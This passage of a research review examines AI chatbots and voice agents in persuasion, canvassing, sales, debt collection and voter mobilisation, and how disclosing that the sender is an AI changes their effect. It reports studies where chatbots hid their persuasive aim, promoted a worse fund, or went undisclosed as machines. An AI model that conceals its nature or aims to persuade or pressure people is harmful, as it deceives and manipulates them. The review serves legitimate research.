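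In the trial reported in *Durably reducing transphobia*, 56 canvassers went door to door among 501 voters in South Florida. The neighbourhoods had supported an earlier anti-LGBT ballot initiative, according to Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers had an effect, so the method doesn't require the canvasser to be transgender. That is mildly encouraging for AI, although all of the canvassers were people who could talk about their own experiences.

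Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, adapted the canvassers' scripts for a social media bot. The bot detected what the person was talking about and chose a suitable message from a prepared set, rather than writing its own. The messages included information and other people's experiences, and the bot encouraged the person to take a transgender person's perspective.

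The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but people dropped out of the groups at different rates. If people who disliked the bot's message were more likely to leave, for example, the message would look more effective than it was. The researchers therefore calculated how large or small the effect could be under different assumptions about the people who left, and that range includes zero. Dropout was a much smaller problem in the petition experiments, where only 3% to 4% of participants left after assignment and there was no evidence that the rate differed between groups.

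A language model can respond more freely than a bot with prepared messages. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, an experiment with 1,108 American adults, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a language model talk to participants about immigration, while a control group had a conversation with the same structure about smartphones. The AI reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14, about a third of the effect that Velez and colleagues got by arguing openly about basic income. Attitudes towards immigrants are presumably harder to change than opinions on a policy that few people have thought about. Five weeks later, around the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

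The transcripts suggest that stories were responsible for the change in attitudes. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information didn't predict any change. The AI has no experiences of its own, so its stories were about other people, but they still seem to have worked.

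By contrast, in the opinion experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations in which persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values, or open questions and listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Such conversations made up 71% of the total. They also cite a separate study in which adding high-quality, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. Perhaps stories help reduce prejudice, while facts help change opinions on policy. But transcripts and persuaders' own reports can't establish this, because participants who are open to changing their minds may also be more willing to swap stories. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign the AI to use one style or the other.

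Deep canvassing by AI also aims to change minds, and neither bot's reported results include any action. The petition chatbots got most of their extra signatures from people who already agreed, so a bot that softens opponents' views may add very few signatures or votes. It might do more as a first step, followed by a request to act once the person has changed their mind.

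## What changes when people know the sender is a machine

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised more money than professional canvassers, but nobody knows whether it would have done so if donors had known it was an AI. Other researchers have kept the message nearly constant and varied what they told people about the sender. Telling people that the sender was a machine cut sales by about 80% in one experiment, but had no detectable effect on how far people changed their opinions in several others. None of these experiments asked anyone to vote, so their implications for mobilisation depend on why their results differ.

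### Phone calls from a voice bot

The 80% figure comes from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 potential customers to get a sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. The calls were highly structured, so their content was similar whether the caller was a human or a chatbot. Only some of the customers called by the chatbot heard at the start that it was a chatbot. The main outcome was whether the customer bought.

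Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by 79.7%. For example, a chatbot that had been selling to 20 customers in every hundred would now sell to about four, which is no better than an inexperienced worker.

The chatbots matched good staff when customers didn't know what they were, so lack of skill can't explain the loss. Customers who knew were curt, had much shorter calls, and saw the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later did less harm, and customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020), Luo attributes the reaction to a wariness of robots that goes back to films like *The Terminator*. But a general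 wariness should show up whenever people learn they are dealing with a machine, and in later experiments it often doesn't.

The loss was much smaller when the call came from a company the recipient already worked with. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes a field experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot dispatcher phoned 11,000 drivers. Telling drivers at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot lowered the chance of a response by about 11%.

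The same experiment tested whether human-like speech could offset the effect of disclosure. Adding interjections and filler words raised the chance of a response by 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9%, and the chance that the driver intended to accept the order by 10.1%. These features also helped when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. On these figures, they would recover about half of the responses lost to disclosure. The researchers think the human-like speech increased trust, since drivers also shared more with the chatbot when it sounded more human.

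A human manner may be less welcome in a chatbot that asks for money. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), 76 people talked to a chatbot that represented a charity. Giving the chatbot a name and a story made it seem more human, but people were no more willing to donate and viewed it more negatively. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect on donations, but the result is a reason not to assume that what worked on truck drivers will work on donors.

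### What people hear and what they believe

Disclosure can only matter if it changes what people believe about the sender. Researchers therefore need to distinguish assigned identity (what they tell people about the sender) from perceived identity (what people believe), because the two can differ a great deal.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, measured both. They recruited 790 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $2 each for a survey and a typed conversation. A chatbot asked them to give some of that money to Save the Children. Some participants saw the name "Jessie" before each of the chatbot's messages, while others saw "Jessie (bot)". Afterwards, everyone privately confirmed how much to give.

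The label had almost no effect on whether people believed they had talked to a human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% believed this, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". Donations did vary with belief. The statistical model implies that roughly 52% of people who thought Jessie was human donated, compared with roughly 41% of those who thought it was a bot. Overall, 45% of participants donated.

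Recognising the sender as a machine may not explain all of that gap. Shi and colleagues randomised only the label, and people's beliefs about the sender depended partly on how the conversation went. In tests, the chatbot misclassified about one reply in six. Some participants said they had identified it as a bot because it wouldn't accept their answer and kept asking. Others thought it was human because its replies seemed heartfelt. A bad conversation could therefore both reveal the bot and put people off donating.

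Shi and colleagues also looked only at participants who believed the label they saw, and found that "Jessie (bot)" reduced donations. Believers in the "Jessie" group thought they were talking to a human, while those in the "Jessie (bot)" group thought they were talking to a bot. The analysis again compares people who reached different conclusions, so random assignment no longer makes the groups alike.

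Personal questions, such as whether the participant had children, did more to increase donations when people thought a human was asking. If this holds up in an experiment that actually changes people's beliefs about who is asking, plan-making questions may also work less well when people know they come from a chatbot.

When a label does change beliefs, researchers can estimate the effect of belief in the same way as they estimate the effect of a phone call on the people reached:

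effect of believing the sender is an AI = effect of the AI label / increase in the share who believe it

This assumes that the label works only by changing beliefs. The formula is no help in Shi and colleagues' experiment, because the denominator is close to zero and has the wrong sign.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an argument for one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. An AI had drafted all the arguments. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. They then measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale.

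Of the people told that an AI wrote the argument, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those told that a human wrote it. The AI label therefore increased belief in an AI author by at least 84 percentage points. Reading an argument raised support by an average of 9.74 points. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing that difference by 0.84, to account for people who didn't believe the label, gives an estimate that believing an AI wrote the argument reduced the increase by about 1.2 points, with a 95% range from a reduction of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.0.

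Gallegos and colleagues tried a different correction, dropping everyone who didn't believe the label. This gives a larger loss of 1.82 points, which is close to statistical significance, but it removes 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. People who doubt that an expert wrote something may also be harder to persuade. If so, dropping them makes the human label seem more persuasive than it is. The estimate of 1.2 points avoids this problem.

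### Conversations about policy

Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that introduced itself as either a human or an AI before arguing for lower college tuition for immigrants. The chatbot raised support by an average of 0.363 points on a five-point scale. The difference between the two introductions was 0.00 points right after the conversation and 0.018 points five weeks later. The immediate estimate is precise enough to rule out that disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by more than about 18%.

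The strength of this evidence depends on whether people believed the chatbot when it claimed to be human. Its messages were typically about 50 words long, a plausible length for a person. But if many participants didn't believe the claim, the two groups held similar beliefs about the sender, and the result is weak evidence of how much less effective a message is when people know a machine sent it.

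This was clearly a problem in a more recent experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that spoke for a campaign promoting it. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both identifying the chatbot as AI. Support for the policy rose 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it.

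When asked, 98% to 99% of participants in every group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no label. In that group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. So the experiment shows that adding a label to an obvious chatbot makes no difference, but not how people would have responded if they had thought they were talking to a human.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which covered the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the requirement to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Leaving early doesn't explain the smaller rise, since these participants wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. They also argued back more, and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the campaign's methods as less acceptable.

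It isn't clear which part of the instructions put people off. Knowing that the adviser has an interest in the outcome may not be enough to do so. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoted the worse of two virtual index funds, which reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, and disclosing the bank's interest, did not weaken its influence. Much of the negative effect in the British experiment may therefore have come from the order to conceal the aim.

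Mobilisation messages usually make their purpose obvious, as when a text asks someone to vote on Tuesday, so disclosing that purpose should change little. Disclosure could reduce the response more when a chatbot discusses an issue for several minutes before presenting a petition, as the chatbots in the British petition experiments did.

### How people judge AI outreach before it happens

People who have agreed to take part in a study can't show whether AI outreach would put them off a campaign. To address this, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine such outreach. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about outreach from a campaign on the other side. The researchers varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would hold the conversation,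 and whether its purpose was to inform or persuade.

Averages on seven-point scales differed between AI and human outreach as follows:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
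| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those in the last row. People thought worse of the AI outreach and of the organisation behind it, but were no less willing to take part. This may be because they were not very keen on talking to a human opponent either. Average willingness was slightly below the middle of the scale in both countries.

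Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the penalties for using AI to be larger when outreach was openly persuasive, but they found no sign of this. In Britain, several of the penalties were smaller for such outreach, perhaps because people already disliked it.

In the British results, the more people said they avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to take part in AI outreach relative to human outreach. People who find political conversations with strangers uncomfortable might therefore prefer an AI. The pattern in the United States was similar but not statistically significant. People there who saw AI as risky were less willing to talk to one.

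These penalties may not apply in full to mobilisation, because turnout campaigns mostly contact people on their side. They may also differ between imagined conversations and real ones. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, the AI label didn't make people judge the campaign more harshly. That result is compatible with the penalties, because nearly everyone in the experiment knew the campaign was using an AI, so any penalty would have applied with or without the label.

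### Who stays on the line

How people behave when an AI calls is more informative than their stated willingness to talk to one. Recent evidence comes mostly from survey researchers, who, like campaigns, struggle to keep strangers on the phone.

In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues had an AI interviewer phone 104 members of an American survey panel in April 2025. Over three days, 70 people picked up at least once. In the introduction, they heard that they were speaking to an AI and could end the call. Twenty-nine of the 70 (41%) hung up during the introduction. The other 41 answered at least one question, and 30 of them finished the survey.

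A campaign calling strangers should expect worse results, because these people had joined a paid panel, chosen to answer surveys by phone, and not opted out of automated ones. But nobody knows how many of the 29 hung up because of the AI. Some people hang up on any caller who asks for half an hour, and the researchers didn't have human interviewers make the same calls for comparison.

An AI caller's technical quality may also matter. In an earlier round in March, 58% of those who picked up didn't get past the introduction. Results improved after the researchers reduced the delays and stuttering in the AI's speech. But other things also changed, including the days of the week and the questions, and the AI was calling the same panel members again, so the improvement could have several causes.

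In *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, Marlar and Leon describe much larger pilots, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages. Gallup is studying response, consent and completion rates, but this account does not report them. Marlar and Leon note that someone who isn't told could complete a whole interview without realising that the interviewer was an AI. *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* describes a plan to randomise 800 people between human and AI callers and follow them from contact to consent to completion. This would provide the human comparison that Leybzon and colleagues lacked.

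AI callers also have to get through to a person. *FEND* (2026) gives the results of 1,000 randomly chosen calls from one company's voice system. A human answered 48.1% of them, while 44.6% went to voicemail or an answering machine and 6.9% to another AI. Phone makers are introducing assistants that screen calls, so the share answered by an AI will probably rise. Some people will then avoid a campaign's AI without hearing it disclose that it is an AI.

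More people seem willing to deal with an AI once they have agreed to take part in something. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today?* reports that 65.8% of 2,120 people already taking an employment survey chose to answer part of it in conversation with a chatbot, though about a third declined. In an earlier pilot on stress, about 79% chose the chatbot.

Job applicants have a much stronger reason to stay on the line. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Henkel (2026) reports a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the decisions in both cases. In an earlier draft, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report that applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly and were about as likely to accept an offer. The experiment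 didn't compare disclosed with undisclosed AI, but it shows that an automated caller can do at least as well as a person when the recipient wants something from the call.

### Why the results differ

The results seem to disagree less when put on a common scale. The table gives the effect of disclosure as a percentage of the AI's effect without disclosure. For opinions, this is a percentage of the change in people's views, with an approximate 95% range.

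| Experiment | Outcome | Effect of saying that the sender is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales calls | Purchases | −80% |
| Calls to truck drivers | Responses | about −11% |
| Chat about college tuition | Opinion | 0% (−18% to +18%) |
| Written arguments, AI label against no label | Opinion | +1% (−18% to +20%) |
| Written arguments, AI label against human label | Opinion | −11% (−30% to +8%) |
| Chat about British policies | Opinion | 0% (−19% to +20%) |

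The opinion experiments all rule out a loss close to 80%, but none rules out a loss of 11%. They are therefore compatible with the truck-driver result, and only the sales calls need a special explanation.

**When people find out.** Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm when it came later in a sales call. One likely reason is that less of the conversation remained for it to affect. But timing can't explain why the sales calls differed from the opinion experiments. Gallegos and colleagues attached the label to the message itself, Chen and colleagues' chatbot introduced itself at the start, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label appeared before the conversation began. If early disclosure were enough to cause a large loss, a large loss should have appeared in these experiments too.

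**Freedom to leave.** The pattern across the studies fits well with the explanation that the effect of disclosure depends on how freely people can leave. Customers could hang up without losing anything, whereas participants in the opinion experiments were being paid to take part. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges, and they acknowledge that their design can't measure whether disclosure stops people from engaging. Truck drivers and job applicants were in between, since they could leave but might lose work by doing so.

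But hanging up can't explain all of the lost sales. If it did, four in five of the people who would have bought must have hung up on hearing the disclosure. In Leybzon and colleagues' survey, only 41% of those who picked up left during the introduction, for any reason. Luo and colleagues also report that their result holds after accounting for hang-ups. People can, however, withdraw from a conversation without hanging up, by giving short answers and not listening. The curt replies and short calls suggest that many customers did this, which paid participants have less reason to do.

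Buying something requires trust in the seller, but the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may do unusually little to weaken AI-written messages because these messages rely on facts and logic. A sender known to be an AI might be less effective when it relies on warmth, or on the recipient's feeling that someone will be disappointed. A label that doesn't change opinions could still reduce signatures or donations, since effects on opinions didn't predict effects on signing in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

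The existing experiments can't separate this explanation from freedom to leave. The two phone experiments measured behaviour among people who could hang up, and the three opinion experiments used paid participants. Shi and colleagues could have separated the two explanations, because they asked paid participants for real donations, but their label didn't change what people believed. An experiment could also measure opinions among people who can hang up. In 2025, about 4,300 Americans talked about politics with an AI in live phone calls for *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study that Dolan (2026) describes in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. The study varied whether the voice sounded male or female, which made no meaningful difference to persuasion. It did not vary whether the caller claimed to be human, but the same design could be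 used to do so.

**Familiarity with AI.** The sales calls took place before ChatGPT existed and the opinion experiments afterwards, so people may have got used to machines in between. Luo and colleagues found a smaller loss among customers with more experience of AI, which supports this. Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference, but their average loss was almost zero, which left little for experience to reduce. They estimated that older people responded 3.1 points less well to the AI label than to the human one. If that is right, it matters for turnout campaigns, because older people vote more.

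Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results from early 2026 show that familiarity has not made people approve of AI outreach. It may, however, have made disclosure redundant in typed conversations. If nearly everyone recognises a chatbot by its style, any loss that comes from being a machine happens without disclosure, and disclosure causes no further loss. Phone calls may be different because current voices can pass for human, so the loss from disclosure that Luo and colleagues measured could still occur there even if it has disappeared from text.

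No one appears to have published a repeat of the sales-call experiment with a current voice system, so the effect of the later date can't be separated from the effect of the different setting. A turnout trial could address this by having the same AI call registered voters with and without a disclosure. It should count everyone who picks up, including those who hang up at once. If turnout would otherwise be 40% and the undisclosed call raised it by 3.3 points, as Ha and Karlan's best script did, detecting an 80% loss of that gain would take about 5,500 answered calls in each group. At a 6% contact rate, that means calling about 92,000 people per group. Detecting an 11% loss would take about 290,000 answered calls per group.

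## Whether people feel answerable to a machine

Mailings that threatened to tell neighbours whether the recipient had voted produced some of the largest effects found in turnout trials, but people may not care what a chatbot thinks of them, or may believe that it thinks nothing. The experiments on disclosure don't settle whether people feel answerable to a machine, because most measured sales or opinions. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people reported coin tosses, played games for money or answered calls about overdue debts.

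### Social habits or a mind that can judge

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and several colleagues argued that people apply the same social rules to computers that they follow with each other. They called this idea Computers Are Social Actors. In one experiment, people who rated a computer's performance on that same computer were more polite than people who rated it elsewhere. Nass and Youngme Moon later argued that people respond socially out of habit to a machine that uses words and takes turns, without stopping to ask whether this makes sense.

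People seem to return favours to computers too. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer and better for the helpful computer, and there were signs that they retaliated against unhelpful ones. By this logic, a chatbot that looks up someone's polling place is more likely to succeed when it then asks them to vote.

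The opposing view is that obligation and shame depend on a mind that can judge. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend expects the friend to think less of them, but they have no such worry with a chatbot if they believe it cannot be disappointed, even if they were polite to it.

Both views could be partly right, since their evidence often comes from different comparisons. Fogg and Nass compared one computer with another, which can show that people respond socially to computers, but not whether they respond as strongly as they do to a person. A campaign that replaces volunteers with a chatbot needs to know how the two responses compare.

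### Lying about coin tosses

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) compared reporting to a machine with reporting to a person. They asked 468 people, recruited through two universities in Zurich, to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid them 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each success. Nobody else could see the tosses, so nobody could prove that a participant had lied. They randomly varied how participants reported.

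Individual lies can't be detected, but a group's cheating rate is easy to estimate. Half of all tosses should succeed. If people report a failed toss as a success with probability m, and never report a success as a failure, the share of tosses reported as successes is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so the cheating rate is m = 2p − 1.

| How people reported | Successes reported | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
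| Voice call with a person | 53.5% and 54.0% (two rounds) | 7% and 8% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 12% |
| Voice robot | 60.1% | 20% |
| Online form | 62.0% and 61.3% (two rounds) | 24% and 23% |

The robot played recordings of the experimenters' voices, yet people cheated about as much with it as with the form, so a human voice was evidently not enough to deter cheating. The groups were small, so the cheating rate with the robot could be from 11% to 29%, but the difference between the robot and voice call rates is statistically significant.

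The kind of lie people told suggests they wanted to look honest to a person. Believable reports of six or seven successes were about equally common with people and machines. Reports of eight or more made up 20.9% of reports to machines and 8.4% of reports to people, when honest reporting would produce 5.5%. In a second experiment, people who had reported suspiciously good luck were more likely to choose the online form over a call.

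A machine observer can still influence people more than no observer. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites an experiment in which people cheated less beside a robot that showed awareness of the situation than when they were alone, even though the robot couldn't intervene. In the paper's own experiment, either a human or a machine had the power to check people's reports, and those who lied risked punishment. People cheated about equally under both when the rules for checking were clear, but cheated more under the machine when the rules were vague. These results suggest that a known consequence deters cheating whoever imposes it, while the vaguer discomfort of being watched depends more on the watcher being human.

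### Cooperating with bots

Lying to a machine may feel harmless because no one obviously loses. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and a player who doesn't cooperate leaves the other worse off. Both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn even more by not cooperating when the other does.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of this game with a human or a bot. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, which separates the effect of players' beliefs about their partner from the effect of how the partner plays.

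In the game, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. But telling people truthfully that their partner was a bot cut cooperation by about ten percentage points, which wiped out the bot's advantage. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human made essentially no difference. However, being told their partner was a bot had no detectable effect on people in the first round, and a single request from a campaign is more like a first round than a later one.

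Newer experiments with language models find a similar loss. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other participant's decisions. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% with a human to 49% with ChatGPT. In another game, the share of people who trusted the other player with money fell from 74% to 62%. When people couldn't tell whether a human or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did with humans.

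People knew that ChatGPT was playing for a real person, who would receive the money, but they still treated that person less well. A campaign therefore can't assume that people will treat its chatbot as considerately as they would treat a volunteer just because humans run the campaign.

Some of the lost cooperation could come from distrust, since people who expect a bot to play selfishly have reason to hold back. But distrust can't explain what people do after their partner has already taken the risk of trusting them. In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, people at that stage sent back slightly less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, 2.35 on average instead of 2.55. So people do seem to feel less bound to return a machine's favour, but the difference is small, and the study's broader measure of reciprocity hardly changed.

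*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants treated the two alike and felt much the same about exploiting either. Their responses suggest that people can feel guilty towards a machine, and that the American results, which matter most for comparison with the turnout trials, may not hold everywhere.

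Experience with a particular bot may help as well. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 975 people chose between human partners and bots that ran on a language model. Telling people which partners were bots made them less willing to choose the bots at first, but it also let them learn over repeated rounds that the bots were more trustworthy. A voter who gets a single text from a stranger's chatbot before an election cannot learn this way.

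### Debt collectors

The stakes in these games were small, and the partners were strangers who had no request to make. Debt collection is closer to mobilisation, because a caller asks someone to do something costly that they probably already feel they ought to do. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied debt collection at a large online lender in China.

The randomised experiment covered 147,424 cases in which a borrower had fallen behind for the second time. In half of the cases, humans made the calls from the second day after the due date. In the other half, an AI made the calls from the second to the fifth day, and humans then took over. The AI could understand replies and choose a suitable answer, but its voice was easy to recognise as a machine's. Human and AI callers both reminded borrowers of the debt, warned them of the consequences and tried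 to get them to promise to pay.

By the fifth day, the AI had collected 38.9% of the overdue money and the humans 51.0%. These figures discount later payments slightly. Once humans took over the AI's cases, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30.

The first call that each borrower answered shows how the gap opened:

| Paid at least part of the debt within | After a call from the AI | After a call from a human |
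|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 1 hour | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| 5 hours | 17.4% | 30.5% |
| The same day | 27.3% | 44.8% |

The AI did as well as humans with people who paid within minutes, who had probably forgotten or already meant to pay. Humans did better with people who took longer, who presumably needed more than a reminder. The results by credit score fit this explanation. For small debts, which the lender left with the AI permanently, the AI's long-run shortfall was only about 2 points among borrowers with good scores and larger among those with poor ones.

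Promises account for some of the difference. Of the borrowers who answered the AI, 44% promised to pay, compared with 65% of those who answered a human. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise to the AI. Of those who made one, 34% paid the same day, compared with 54% of those who promised a human. The 54% is more impressive because the humans also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay that day.

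A research assistant checked 100 promises the AI had recorded and found that borrowers had not made 16 of them. If borrowers wrongly recorded as promising paid at the same rate as those who promised the AI nothing (22%), the payment rate among those who did promise would be about 37%, still far below 54%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that a promise to an AI creates less sense of obligation. That is the most natural reading, but borrowers chose whether to promise, and human callers may have won promises from different kinds of people than the AI did. Human callers also followed up faster after a promise, typically ringing again within about an hour and a half, while the AI waited over three and a half hours. But Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer intervals between the AI's calls explain only 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap in collections on the first day of calling.

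A bigger difficulty is that the AI was a poor conversationalist. It sorted everything borrowers said into seven categories, and its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, against 47 for humans. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being bad at the job. Upgrades during 2021 and 2022 improved the AI's collections without closing the gap with human callers, but these systems were much cruder than current language models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one. People did not simply hang up on the AI, since its calls were about as likely as human calls to end within ten seconds. That is better than one might expect from the large loss that disclosure caused in the earlier sales calls.

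The damage also outlasted the AI's calls. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 0.7 points less of the original debt. They were 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Starting with an inexperienced human or a weekend call also reduced early payments, but that loss disappeared within days. Those human calls were still much more effective than the AI's, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lasting harm came from the caller being a machine. A campaign that plans to have a chatbot ask for a vote and a volunteer ask for a donation later still has reason to worry that the first request will make the second less effective.

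Some of what makes an AI less effective may also make it more pleasant to deal with. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI collectors among 3,514 people in 11 European countries. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*, participants were reacting to scripted calls and felt less judged by the AI. Two of the three researchers work for a collection firm, and reactions to a scripted call don't show whether people would repay. But the finding fits the coin-toss results. If people feel less judged, more of them may be willing to talk, but fewer may feel obliged to act afterwards.

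### The speaker and the audience

A social pressure message has a speaker, who delivers it, and an audience, who will learn what the recipient did. When a human caller says "I'll check whether you voted", the caller is both. In the Michigan mailing that threatened to tell the neighbours, researchers were the speaker and the neighbours were the audience. If an AI replaced the researchers as the speaker, the audience would still be human.

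In Gerber and colleagues' model of voting, social pressure is απ, or how much the recipient cares about being found out times the chance of it. With two possible audiences, this becomes

pressure = α₁π₁ + α₂π₂

where 1 stands for the speaker and 2 for the neighbours. If people don't mind what a machine knows, α₁ falls towards zero. The second term stays the same as long as recipients believe that the neighbours really will hear. Without the part that came from being watched by researchers, the Michigan effect would still be 7.4 points instead of 8.1. The speaker was also barely present, since the message was a letter. An AI that writes the letter changes even less than an AI that makes a call.

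In the coin-toss experiment, people cheated more when they reported to a machine, even though human experimenters arranged the payments either way. This may mean that a human audience in the background is too remote to matter. However, the experimenters could never know whether a particular person had lied, whereas a voting record leaves no doubt, and a neighbour who sees it lives next door. The auditor experiment suggests that this certainty is important, because the machine did as well as the human once people knew how the checking worked. A machine is likely to do worst with a vague hint that "others may find out", so an AI's message should state which organisation will send the list, to whom and on what date.

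Debt collectors also involve people the borrower knows. The Chinese lender had each borrower name two "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, whom callers could ring. Until April 2022, human callers rang these contacts far more than the AI did in the first four days of a delinquency. The lender then stopped all calls to contacts before the fifth day. After the change, the AI's shortfall by day four fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Other things may have changed at the same time, but Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that calling the contacts is a powerful tactic.

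The remaining 9.4 points show that the speaker also matters, at least on the phone. The AI collected less even though its script warned that the lender might contact the borrower's family or colleagues. The experiment didn't vary that warning, so nobody knows how much it achieved or whether it would have worked better from a human.

None of these studies checked whether people voted after a disclosed AI sent them a social pressure message. Resistbot's reminders came closest, but they applied no social pressure. A direct test would send everyone the same voting records and the same promise to tell the neighbours, and vary only whether a named person or an AI signs the message. Suppose the human version raised turnout from 40% by 2.45 points, the average effect of social pressure mail in low-interest elections. Testing whether the AI version has only half that effect would take about 25,000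 people in each group.

### Promises, thanks and reminders from an AI

Pledges to vote seem likely to lose more of their effect than threats to tell the neighbours when an AI delivers the message, because often only the person who hears a promise knows about it. In the debt figures, the AI obtained about two-thirds as many promises as humans did. Borrowers who promised the AI were 13 points more likely to pay that day than those who talked to it without promising, about half the 25-point difference for humans. Multiplying these two ratios gives a crude estimate that pledges to an AI would produce roughly a third of the extra votes that pledges to a person do. That is probably too pessimistic for a modern chatbot, and it treats the whole difference between promisers and others as the effect of promising. A campaign could avoid some of the loss by having the AI collect the pledge on behalf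 of a named volunteer who will read it.

Thanks should work less well when they come from an AI, to the extent that their effect depends on warmth. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people take part in typed conversations designed to create closeness. In emotional conversations, the AI's words created more closeness than humans' did when the researchers labelled the AI as human, but labelling it as an AI removed this advantage.

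It is less clear whether people feel obliged to return a machine's favour. Fogg and Nass found that people repay a helpful computer, and Dvorak and colleagues found that people repaid a decision only slightly less when ChatGPT had made it. A chatbot that has helped someone may therefore have a reasonable chance of success when it asks for something small. But Resistbot had sent its users' messages to Congress for free, and its reminder had only a tiny effect in the 2018 midterms, which suggests that such goodwill produces few extra votes in a high-profile election.

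Reminders should carry over best, since they don't require anyone to feel answerable. The debt results suggest that timing will matter more for an AI than for a person. The AI did as well as human callers at getting people to pay within minutes, but fell behind over the following hours. Borrowers could pay on their phones as soon as the call ended. Voters can seldom act that quickly, but they can request a postal ballot online, or leave for the polling place if the message arrives while it is open.

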